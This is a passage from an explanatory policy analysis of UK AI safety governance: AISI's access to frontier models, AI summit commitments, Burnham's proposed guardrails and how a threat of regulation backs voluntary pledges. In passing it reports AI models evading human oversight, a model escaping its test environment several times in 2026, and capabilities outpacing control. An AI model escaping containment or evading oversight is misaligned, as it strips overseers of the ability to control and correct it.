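Access came back quickly, which supports the opposite reading. Narayan lobbied for the reversal and gave some of the credit to a gathering of AI executives hosted by King Charles, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain could offer testing capacity in those talks. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, noted when he criticised Anthropic's decision that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. American agencies also use these models, so they benefit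 if AISI finds a flaw that their own testers missed. Other governments had asked to learn from AISI after its Mythos tests in April, which gave Britain some standing as a partner.

Nobody has shown that Washington restored access for these reasons, though they would be good ones. American officials may simply have finished their review of the September models. The Business Times took the reversal as part of a softer American line on AI safety more broadly, since Trump's new task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents. The claim that British persuasion succeeded comes largely from the British side.

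Leverage of this kind is also likely to be weakest when AISI needs it most. Washington gives up little by letting an ally test a model that is only slightly better than the last one. But if a new model could break into American government networks through weaknesses that officials had not yet repaired, they would have a serious reason to withhold it from allies. Britain would still want to test the model, because its own networks might have the same weaknesses. Such a conflict is plausible, since the reported purpose of the September request was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners.

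The episode is therefore better evidence that Washington can interrupt access than that London can reliably restore it. Narayan came close to saying this when he warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI depend less on early access by helping to build a British industry of private AI testers and doing more research on how to identify and trace AI agents. This work would keep the institute useful during another interruption, but ministers could not use it to find out what an unreleased model can do.

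### Would a British statute have helped?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the loss of Mythos 5.1 by arguing that governments should make independent testing mandatory. An institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", he wrote. Whether such a law would have worked in September depends on how much power Britain has over a developer based abroad.

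Parliament can impose duties on any company that serves British customers, even one based abroad. Enforcing those duties is harder if the company has no staff or assets in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 under the Online Safety Act for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay, and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. Enforcement would be easier against frontier developers, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, and all three sell to British businesses.

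Enforcing a law against American companies may also reduce the goodwill that Britain needs elsewhere. Preston Byrne, a lawyer who has represented 4chan, suggested in September that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship". His work for 4chan gives him an interest in that view, but the Trump administration has made similar complaints about British rules on online speech.

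A bigger difficulty is that the developer's own government may tell it not to share. The reported message from Washington in September was a request rather than an order, so a company could lawfully decline it. A British duty would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to do so, because they could have told the White House that launching in Britain without a test would break British law. Schelling's negotiators gained strength in the same way, by pointing to limits set by Congress.

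A company can refuse an informal request from American officials, but ignoring an export restriction like the one in June would risk prosecution at home. The company would almost certainly deny the British access instead. A British statute might even make such restrictions more common. If it gave companies a legal reason to refuse informal requests, American officials who cared enough could turn to export law.

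Britain could respond by requiring a test before a model can be sold there. This would put some pressure on the developer of a model meant for general sale, such as Opus 5.5, which would lose British revenue until it complied. If Washington still insisted on testing the model first, it would probably launch later in Britain than elsewhere. AISI would be able to test it before British customers used it, although people in other countries would already be using it.

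The same condition would have done very little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. Ministers would have had to threaten the company's other products, which British firms were already using and which might have passed every test. The European Union offers a partial comparison. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, but ENISA, a separate agency without those powers, did not get Mythos 5.1. This was not a failure of the act, but a law that works through the market still gives officials little leverage over a model that is not offered there.

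A developer would also ask whether Britain would carry out the threat. Blocking a leading model would hurt British companies that had planned around it and take a useful tool away from network defenders. In two government pilots, frontier AI helped find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities, according to The Tribune. Criminals outside Britain could keep using the blocked model against British targets. The United States might also retaliate, since Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", as Business Standard reports. In the earlier worked example, this means C would be high, and a developer could reasonably bet that ministers would back down.

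Parliament could lower C by choosing milder penalties. A fine based on British revenue, or a ban on selling to government departments, would harm the country less than blocking a model for everyone, so ministers would be more willing to use it. These penalties might be enough to sway a company that merely found testing inconvenient, though they would not persuade a company to break American export law.

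An access law would therefore have been most useful in early 2024, when developers were slow to cooperate and, as far as is known, no foreign government was blocking access. It could have specified the model version, the notice period, the state of the safeguards and the right to publish, all of which the Bletchley statement left open. In September 2026, it would have made a quiet request from the White House harder to follow, and it could have required AISI to tell Parliament within days that it had not received a model. It would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 if Washington was determined to keep the model in the United States.

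Britain would need an agreement with the US government for that. The agreement could let American testers go first but require them to pass each model to AISI within, for example, ten days, and always before release. A later president could withdraw, but would have to break a stated commitment to an ally. For now, Britain relies on persuasion. At the end of November, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

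## What AI summits commit governments to

Burnham's request to the companies is part of a larger plan for governments to agree on AI safety at a summit in Manchester in 2027. Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and how well they have kept the promises they made there is a guide to what a fifth agreement might achieve.

A summit can produce a declaration, a new body, a company pledge or a date for the next meeting. A declaration is a text that governments endorse together. Unlike a treaty, it creates no legal duties, and much of it usually consists of statements that a government can't break. For example, if a government "recognises" a risk and then does nothing about it, outsiders can't show that it no longer recognises the risk. They can check whether a government has complied only where the declaration names an action and a date.

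A promise to create a new body is relatively easy to check, because a year later people can see whether it has staff and money and what it has published. How easily a company pledge can be checked depends on its wording. Outsiders could see whether companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul by the deadline, but not whether a company had correctly judged a risk to be intolerable. A promise to meet again on a set date is the easiest to check, but keeping it doesn't necessarily make any model safer.

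| Summit | Main text | Endorsed by | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 governments | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on AI impact | More than 80 governments | Yes | Yes | Yes |

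### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to study the risks together and develop policies suited to them, but each government could choose its own policies. Participants made more definite promises alongside the declaration. Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes, a group of governments and companies reached an understanding on testing, and the participants asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead a report on the state of the science. South Korea and France agreed to host the next meetings.

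A year later both institutes existed and were working together. AISI lists joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. Bengio had published an interim report, and the Seoul summit had taken place. The Bletchley summit, where Rishi Sunak announced AISI, may deserve only part of the credit for the institute. The Malaysian newspaper The Star traces it to Sunak's meeting with the heads of three AI companies in May 2023.

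The French summit took place about three months later than planned and under a different name. In early 2024 the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* referred to "the next AI Safety Summits in the Republic of Korea and France", but France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. China, whose signature was the diplomatic success of the Bletchley summit, sent a delegation to Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

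At the Seoul summit, governments came closest to committing to act under specified conditions. Ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks unless somebody reduced them. Their examples included helping terrorists make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. They were to develop proposals in time for the French summit. If they had succeeded, governments and developers would have had a common standard for judging worrying test results.

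By May 2025, governments had not agreed on any shared thresholds, although a network of safety institutes was running and many companies had published frameworks with thresholds of their own. No minister announced an end to the work, but the Paris statement did not mention it. Governments had promised to develop proposals, not to adopt them, so it was hard to say who had broken the promise.

The Paris statement dealt mainly with access to AI, its effects on work and its energy use. Britain and the United States refused to sign. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security, though Britain did sign narrower agreements in Paris on cyber security and sustainability. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Refusing to sign is therefore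 weak evidence, by itself, of how seriously a government takes the risks.

The most visible new body from the Paris summit was Current AI, a foundation that supports AI projects in the public interest and started with pledges of $400 million. It was still operating a year later, and India had hosted the next summit as planned. But AI safety, the subject for which Sunak had called the first summit, had become one topic among many.

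In New Delhi, the United States and China again endorsed the same declaration. It supported wider access to computing power, a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy, and cooperation on science and training, all on a voluntary basis. Several developers separately promised to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Switzerland agreed to host the next summit in 2027.

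It is too early for a one-year check on the New Delhi declaration, and its text contains few deadlines to check. Governments did not revive the thresholds from Seoul. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government still endorsed the declaration. It could do both because the declaration required nothing it did not already want to do, and a long list of signatories can be a sign of such undemanding terms.

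### The report and the network

The *International AI Safety Report* is probably the most durable result of Bletchley. An interim version came out for Seoul, the first full edition for Paris and a second edition for New Delhi. About 100 experts contribute to it, and more than 30 governments and international organisations have nominated advisers, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. The report summarises the evidence and does not recommend policies, which has made it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it.

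British ministers have used the report. Kyle (2025), then science secretary, sent the final version to the chair of the Commons science committee on the day it was published in January 2025. In a later letter about AISI, Kyle cited the report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The United States supported the first edition but not the second. The report survived this because AISI provides the secretariat and no single government can veto the text. The report adds to what governments know, and a minister who ignores a published warning may later be embarrassed, but it doesn't oblige any government to act.

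The network of safety institutes grew out of a statement by ten countries and the EU in Seoul. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members. Members have run joint tests to find out why two institutes can get different results from the same model, for example because they phrase a question differently. This is useful because a company could otherwise dismiss an unwelcome finding by citing a milder one from another country.

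In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops "safety" and "institutes", in keeping with the American and British decisions to rename their own bodies.

The British and American institutes have cooperated more closely than the network as a whole. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes both institutes' voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2025, and the two were still publishing joint results in July 2026. However, network membership does not entitle one institute to a model that another has. AISI went without Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 even though Britain was coordinating the network at the time.

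### How often governments keep summit promises

Nobody has systematically scored whether governments keep their AI summit commitments, but research groups at the University of Toronto do this for G7 and G20 summits. After each summit, they go through the published texts and count the commitments, which can run into the hundreds. They then select a couple of dozen that seem important and look for evidence of what each member did to meet them before the next summit.

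A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 if it did nothing or did the opposite. The researchers average the scores and convert them to a percentage:

compliance = 50 × (average score + 1).

Suppose that ten of 20 members keep a promise fully, eight keep part of it and two ignore it. Scoring these outcomes as 1, 0 and −1 gives an average of (10 − 2)/20, or 0.4, which becomes 70% on a scale where −1 is 0% and 1 is 100%. If all 20 kept only part of the promise, compliance would be 50%.

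On this measure, G20 members have averaged about 71% since 2008, and G7 members about three-quarters over a much longer period. Partial compliance earns half the marks, so the 71% is not the share of promises that governments fully kept.

The method has other weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They do not choose the commitments at random, so the average may not hold for the ones they leave out. They rely on public evidence, much of it from governments describing their own actions, and students do a lot of the scoring. A period of about a year suits a promise to launch a programme better than a promise to change an industry. The score also covers what a government did but not whether it worked.

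Measured compliance with summit promises depends heavily on the method. *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (1992), by the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, judged the G7's economic promises by measurable results, such as whether inflation fell, and credited governments with only about a third of what they had promised. A government that passed an anti-inflation budget but still had high inflation would score well under the Toronto method but poorly under this one.

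Neither study can easily show that a summit changed anything. Diplomats often write into a communiqué what their governments already plan to do, and a government that then carries out its plans is scored as fully compliant. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the companies' pledges to the White House. The G20 average is therefore a poor predictor of compliance with an agreement that would require governments to confront AI developers, because it includes easy promises as well as hard ones, and such an agreement would be hard to keep.

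### The statement of 30 November 2026

Andy Burnham set out his plan at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the House of Commons select committees question the prime minister a few times a year. He began with a letter from AISI's directors, which he had received the day before and published that afternoon. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it, but said they "remain highly uncertain".

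The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the directors also said current safety techniques had "significant limitations". According to Inc. Russia (2026), a business news site, the letter's evidence includes OpenAI, where the average researcher now supervises AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. The directors warned that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking. They also admitted that many of their figures came from the developers' own estimates, and that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress.

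Burnham went a little further than his advisers when he told the Liaison Committee that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". The directors had called the prospect highly uncertain. Some news reports attribute the quotation to their letter, but the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records it as Burnham's own remark, made between two quotations from the letter. Burnham published the letter, so anyone can compare it with what he said.

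Andy Burnham proposed four guardrails for AI, which 10 Downing Street published the same day. He wants the G20 to adopt them as part of a "Manchester Compact" at its leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

| Guardrail | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Which tests would show this, and who would step in |
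| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | What counts as an incident, whom to tell and how soon |
| Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks | Who picks the experts, when they see a model and whether they may publish |
| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Whether developers may still publish model weights |

The guardrails are aims, so they do badly on content, the first of the four tests. The same Downing Street statement shows that officials can be more exact. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, essential services would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face fines, whereas AI developers are only meant to be "quick". Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, was also more specific than the prime minister about independent checks. She wants evaluators to have access before a release rather than after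 it, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026).

The vagueness may be deliberate, because details can drive governments away before talks start. The guardrail on bad actors is likely to cause an argument once someone spells it out. Burnham told the committee that developers should keep models in the hands of good actors. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights, which companies in China, France and the United States do.

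AISI may supply some of the missing detail. Downing Street promised that AISI would publish "new international standards for discussion" before the December 2026 G20 meeting in Miami. Inc. Russia describes them as drafts of voluntary standards for monitoring frontier models, being open about automated research and managing risk. This promise does better on the four tests than any other in the statement, because it names who will publish what and by when. It is also entirely within the government's power to keep.

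Britain has more capacity to back its proposals than most countries would, because AISI already exists. Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other governments and to companies, which could win support for the Compact but will also take up its scientists' time. The Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but Downing Street did not say how it would divide the money. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs and which could settle disputes between a department that wants an investment and one that is worried about a model. But he can abolish the committee as easily as he created it, and cabinet committees normally meet in secret.

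The statement imposes almost no constraint on companies, because Burnham has only "asked" for their cooperation. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, pressed him on whether they would cooperate, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records the prime minister's reply that he had been talking to the companies directly and that even they were becoming worried. He called the guardrails "the start of a conversation about global guardrails". Even if the companies' worry is sincere, they could support rules in general and still object to one that delays their next product.

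The timetable is also a problem, because the leaders will not meet in Manchester until the end of 2027, and AISI's directors warned that automated research could speed up progress considerably during that year. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait so long, according to The Straits Times. The directors also noted that companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. An agreement that covered only testing before release would miss the models that most worried the directors.

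### The American position

The United States is home to most frontier developers, and President Trump has dismissed the idea behind the Compact. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, 2026). Burnham nonetheless told MPs that AI lacked guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase".

The United States objects more to international rules than to safety controls. Three days after Burnham spoke, Trump's officials were setting dates with six companies for internal controls and outside auditors under the White House Accord, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Burnham proposed something similar in his guardrail on independent experts. The United States might therefore sign a Compact that repeated what American companies had already promised the White House. That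 Compact would add little for Britain, because the Accord gives no government a right to see a model.

The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition could keep the whole group from adopting a stronger text. The other members could still act without the United States, as they did in November 2025, when it boycotted the Johannesburg summit and the other leaders issued a declaration. Britain seems to be preparing for something similar. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the government wants to use its presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing".

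A coalition without the United States could agree on common tests, share its institutes' findings and perhaps set common conditions for selling AI in its markets. Developers would find it harder to ignore than Britain alone. But it would have no authority over how American companies train models at home, and the White House could still ask those companies to withhold new models from foreign testers. Metreweli argued that cooperation has to include China, despite the threat it poses to British security, because a model can create risks everywhere, whoever releases it.

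### Does hosting a summit prove commitment?

Ministers and their supporters often treat hosting a summit as evidence that a government is serious. They argue that a government would not pay for an expensive summit unless it cared about the subject, and that a government that cares will keep its promises.

Summits take money, officials' time and a good deal of the prime minister's attention. In 2023 Sunak chose to devote these to AI when nobody expected him to. The Manchester summit is weaker evidence of commitment, because Britain takes over the G20 in 2027 by rotation and would have to host a summit whatever its subject. Burnham chose to put AI at the top of the agenda, which leaves less room for trade, debt or climate, but this is a much smaller sacrifice than Sunak made.

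A government may also host a summit for reasons other than concern about safety. A summit brings foreign leaders and company executives to the host country, which can help attract investment. France used the Paris meeting to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI. Britain, which cannot match American or Chinese spending on AI, gains influence by bringing others together, and Burnham spoke of the country's "convening role". Hosting would therefore make sense even for a government with little interest in safety, though this does not mean that ministers are insincere.

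The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a government that cares will keep its promises. Hosting a summit is mostly what Fearon calls a sunk cost, so it gives the host no new reason to act on what it signed. The French summit was already planned when Britain hosted Bletchley, yet Britain declined to sign the text that France produced, possibly for good reasons.

Burnham has partly committed himself by naming an agreement and a date, because it will be obvious if the leaders leave Manchester without a Compact. But a weak agreement would spare him most of the embarrassment of having none, so as November 2027 approaches, he will have more reason to accept whatever wording the most reluctant government will sign. He could reduce this temptation by saying now what the Compact must contain to be worth signing, such as a deadline for reporting incidents.

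Summits can help build support for a law. Ministers who declared in front of foreign leaders that AI could cause catastrophe will find it harder to tell their own parliament that no law is needed. Officials also leave with definitions and drafts they can use in a bill. South Korea's parliament passed an AI law in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, although its members had been working on earlier versions for years and might well have passed it anyway.

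A summit can also take the place of a law, because ministers can point to it when asked what they are doing. In September 2026 Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. The government replied that Britain had the world's best-funded AI security institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute is an achievement of the Bletchley period, but Jones had asked for rules, which the institute cannot make or enforce.

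Britain has so far followed the second course. After the Bletchley and Seoul summits, the government began drafting a bill that would reportedly have made the companies' voluntary commitments binding, as the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* noted. On 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) told MPs only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

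## The threat of regulation behind a voluntary scheme

A government that keeps a law under consideration may get some of the law's effect without passing it. Companies have a reason to go along with a voluntary scheme if they expect refusing to lead to something worse. This threat could explain why companies keep pledges that carry no penalty, but it works only while they believe that refusing would make the law more likely.

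### When a threat is enough

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) presents an economic model in which a regulator and a polluter can reach a voluntary agreement under the threat of legislation. An agreement can benefit both, because the polluter chooses the cheapest way to reach the goal and the regulator avoids the expense of writing and enforcing rules.

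A simple condition in the spirit of their later paper, Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, shows when a company will agree. Let k be the cost of complying with the voluntary scheme, L the cost that a law would impose on the company, and q the chance that refusing brings the law. The company complies when

k < qL.

Suppose early testing costs a developer 3 units, in staff time and a later launch, and a law would cost it 20. The developer complies if q, the probability that refusing leads to the law, is above 3/20, or 15%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that a threat can work even when the law is unlikely.

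The condition also limits what a government can ask for, because a company will reject any pledge that costs it more than qL. Ministers can get a pledge that costs the company almost 10 if q is 50%, but only almost 2 if q is 10%. A weak threat may therefore produce a pledge that costs the company little instead of an open refusal, and ministers can hold a signing ceremony for that pledge just as they could for a more costly one.

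Segerson and Miceli also found in the later paper that the outcome depends on bargaining power. If the regulator can make a final offer, it can push the company close to qL. If the company can make the final offer, it will offer the least that the regulator prefers to an uncertain fight over legislation. Developers are well placed to bargain because they hold the unreleased models that officials want to see.

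Strictly, q is how much refusing raises the chance that the law passes. If a law has a 40% chance of passing after a refusal and a 30% chance if the company cooperates, q is only 10%. Cooperation then saves the company 2 on average and costs it 3, so it refuses. A law that everybody thinks is certain to pass gives a company no more reason to cooperate in the meantime than a law nobody expects, though the company may start preparing for it.

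A threat against a whole industry also lets each company leave the work to the others. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models firms that will face an emissions tax unless the industry as a whole meets a target, and finds that some of them still have an incentive to take part. A firm will stay in if its departure would end the agreement and trigger the tax for every firm. The largest AI developers are probably in this position, because a refusal by OpenAI or Google would be widely reported. A minor signatory of the Seoul commitments could reasonably hope that no government would legislate because it dropped out.

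The model assumes that companies dislike the law. OpenAI recently told Britain that it needs AI-specific rules with a central role for AISI, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspects that some developers want regulation because it would keep out smaller rivals. For a company like that, L could be close to zero or negative, and a general threat of regulation would not frighten it. It might still fear a particular law, such as one that let officials delay its releases. A government that wants to use the threat therefore has to give some idea of what the law would contain.

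### What delay does to the threat

If companies comply with a voluntary scheme, the government has no need to legislate, so the absence of a law doesn't prove that its threat to regulate was empty. Missed deadlines that the government set for acting are better evidence, because a government that was bluffing would miss all of them.

Suppose a developer starts out 60% sure that the government is serious, meaning that it would answer a refusal with a law. Even a serious government misses half of its dates for producing a bill, because drafting is slow and parliamentary time is short. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the developer's estimate after one missed date is

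(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.43.

Each further missed date lowers it again.

| Missed dates | q | Most the developer will pay to comply (qL, with L = 20) | Does it comply at k = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 12.0 | Yes |
| 1 | 43% | 8.6 | Yes |
| 2 | 27% | 5.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 16% | 3.2 | Yes, barely |
| 4 | 9% | 1.7 | No |

Officials may not notice that the threat is weakening, because the developer keeps complying for a long time. They would notice sooner if they asked for something that cost the developer more. If the request cost 6, the developer would stop complying after the second missed date.

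How fast q falls depends on the reasons for the delay. If a serious government would normally keep four dates out of five, two missed dates bring q down to 6%. A good excuse slows the decline because companies conclude that even a serious government would have been late.

Delay also lowers the present cost of the law to a company. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year treats a cost of 20 in three years as a cost of 15 today, so q must exceed 20% instead of 15%. AI developers may discount more steeply, since a model released this month may be obsolete before the law takes effect.

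### Salt in English food

Unlike AI policy, England's effort to cut salt has a direct measure of results under two voluntary schemes. Researchers can estimate how much salt people eat by testing their urine, without relying on food companies' claims about their recipes.

In 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a public body that works at arm's length from ministers, set out to reduce average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. It relied on persuasion. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*, the agency consulted the industry and then published targets for 85 types of food in 2006. It also tracked the salt in products through a databank, surveyed the population's intake and ran a campaign to make shoppers want less salt.

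Between 2004 and 2011, the salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57% and in sweet biscuits by 25%. Average intake was down to 8.6 grams a day by 2008, according to the *Systematic Review on International Salt Reduction Policy in Restaurants*. *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* (Millett, Laverty and colleagues, 2012) estimated from urine samples that daily intake in England fell by 0.175 grams a year from 2003 to 2007. These reductions still left the agency well short of its goal.

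The coalition government elected in 2010 moved nutrition policy from the agency to the Department of Health. In 2011 it launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which let companies choose which pledges to sign. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, presented it as an alternative to state regulation, so companies had less reason to expect a law if they did little. *To Legislate or Not to Legislate?* reports that British salt experts blamed the change of government for three years of slower progress.

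Later measurements support them. *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake, cardiovascular disease and gastric cancer burdens* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2019) compared trends in salt intake before and after the Deal began. Before 2011, men's daily intake had been falling by 0.20 grams a year and women's by 0.12 grams. Afterwards, the annual falls were 0.11 and 0.07 grams, a little over half the earlier pace.

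The weaker threat of regulation is only one possible cause of the slowdown. The agency lost its role in the same period, its consumer campaign had ended, and companies had probably made the easiest cuts first. Many had already reported meeting the 2010 targets by 2009, so some slowdown was likely under any scheme. The later trend is also based on only a few surveys. The comparison therefore can't show how large the threat's effect was.

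The comparison shows that two voluntary schemes can have very different results even when they cover the same industry and neither is backed by law. AI pledges have more in common with the Responsibility Deal than with the agency's programme. Under the Seoul commitments, for instance, each company sets its own thresholds, and no official checks whether it has kept to them.

### The British bill that did not arrive

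Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hardly used the threat of a law. The King's Speech of November 2023 set out the government's plans for legislation in the new session of Parliament. Afterwards, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, whether to expect an AI bill that session, and she said no.

Labour made the threat explicit. Before the 2024 election, Peter Kyle, who became science secretary after it, promised to put the voluntary codes for frontier AI "on a statutory footing". PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* later quoted those words back at him. The manifesto was more specific than most such threats because it named both the target and the instrument. It promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Edwards and Bond recalled in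 *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

The new government's first King's Speech, in July 2024, was already weaker. Ministers said they "will legislate" on employment but would only "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on AI. In an annotated copy of *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the employment promise is followed by the name of a bill, but the AI promise is not. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a research organisation that studies AI and society, welcomed the commitment on AI and urged ministers to introduce a bill as soon as they could.

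Observers expected a UK AI bill by the end of 2024. By March 2025 they expected it in the summer "if at all", according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). In June a Conservative MP asked when the proposals would come, and Chris Bryant, a technology minister, replied that the government would introduce them as soon as it had them, according to Westminster Brief. In July ministers told the House of Lords that they were preparing a consultation, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

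By then the plan had changed from a short bill on frontier AI to a broader one that would also cover copyright. Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* gave the next King's Speech, expected in May 2026, as the earliest date for the broader bill. That speech contained no AI bill either. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found AI only as a minor part of other proposals, such as one to let companies try out new products under relaxed rules.

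The consultation did not appear in autumn 2025 or spring 2026. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has introduced his own AI bill, summed up the first 20 months in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* as "no bill, no consultation and very little comment". He added that the government had indicated that frontier AI needed primary legislation (an act of Parliament). If so, ministers were not delaying to find out whether a law was necessary.

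### The reasons ministers gave

The first long delay was reportedly meant to keep Britain in step with the United States, where Trump had just returned to office. Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, calls this the "Washington effect" and argues that American caution about regulation made other governments more cautious. The excuse is plausible, because Britain had good reasons to avoid a quarrel with its main ally. But developers could infer from it that the bill depended on American politics as well as on their own conduct. If a company's behaviour has little influence on whether a law passes, q is low even when ministers sincerely want the law.

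Combining frontier safety with copyright was also understandable, since Parliament has limited time and both subjects involve the same companies. But it tied a bill about a handful of developers to a dispute between the technology and creative industries, which made delay more likely. It also meant that a developer could no longer avoid the bill by behaving well on safety, because ministers would still have to settle the copyright question.

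In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, gave the Lords a different answer. She reminded them that AI was already subject to regulation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Narayan later described the policy to MPs as "robust regulation at the point of use", Westminster Brief reports. Under this approach a medical regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks. This makes sense for many everyday uses of AI, but it does little about a model that escapes its test environment before anyone has bought it, which happened several times in 2026.

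Narayan went further at Labour's autumn conference in 2026, where he declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and because its copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. Breese (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026) put the claim to John Buyers, a lawyer, who thought it overstated. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners, but the law doesn't forbid it to train.

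A larger weakness of the argument is that restricting training in the UK gives an American developer no reason to cooperate with AISI, because developers train most frontier models abroad and sell them in Britain. In Getty Images v Stability AI, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

### What happened when companies fell short

The government's response to broken promises is better evidence of whether it would regulate than the number of missed deadlines. Most of the original Seoul signatories did not fully meet the February 2025 deadline for publishing safety frameworks. In July 2025, an MP asked what ministers were doing to make the signatories honour their commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, answered that the government expected them to "stand by their agreements" and that AISI was talking to the main developers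 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, 2025). She mentioned no penalty and did not connect the missing frameworks with the promised bill.

A developer that read it would have learned that missing a deadline led to further discussion. The Seoul deadline was the most obvious opportunity for ministers to warn that breaking a voluntary commitment would bring forward a binding requirement. They did not give that warning publicly, though they may have said more in private.

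AISI's access to models nevertheless improved between 2024 and early 2026, even as the prospect of the bill receded. If companies had cooperated mainly out of fear of the bill, access should have worsened. More likely, k was small for most companies, because AISI gave them skilled testing for free and could not stop a release. A developer whose k is close to zero will cooperate at almost any q. The improvement in access is therefore weak evidence of what companies would do if Britain asked for something they disliked.

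### "We will legislate wherever necessary"

The incidents of summer 2026 revived the threat of regulation. In September a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume" existing rules would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Andy Burnham had become prime minister only in July, so companies had some reason to judge him separately from the government that missed the earlier dates.

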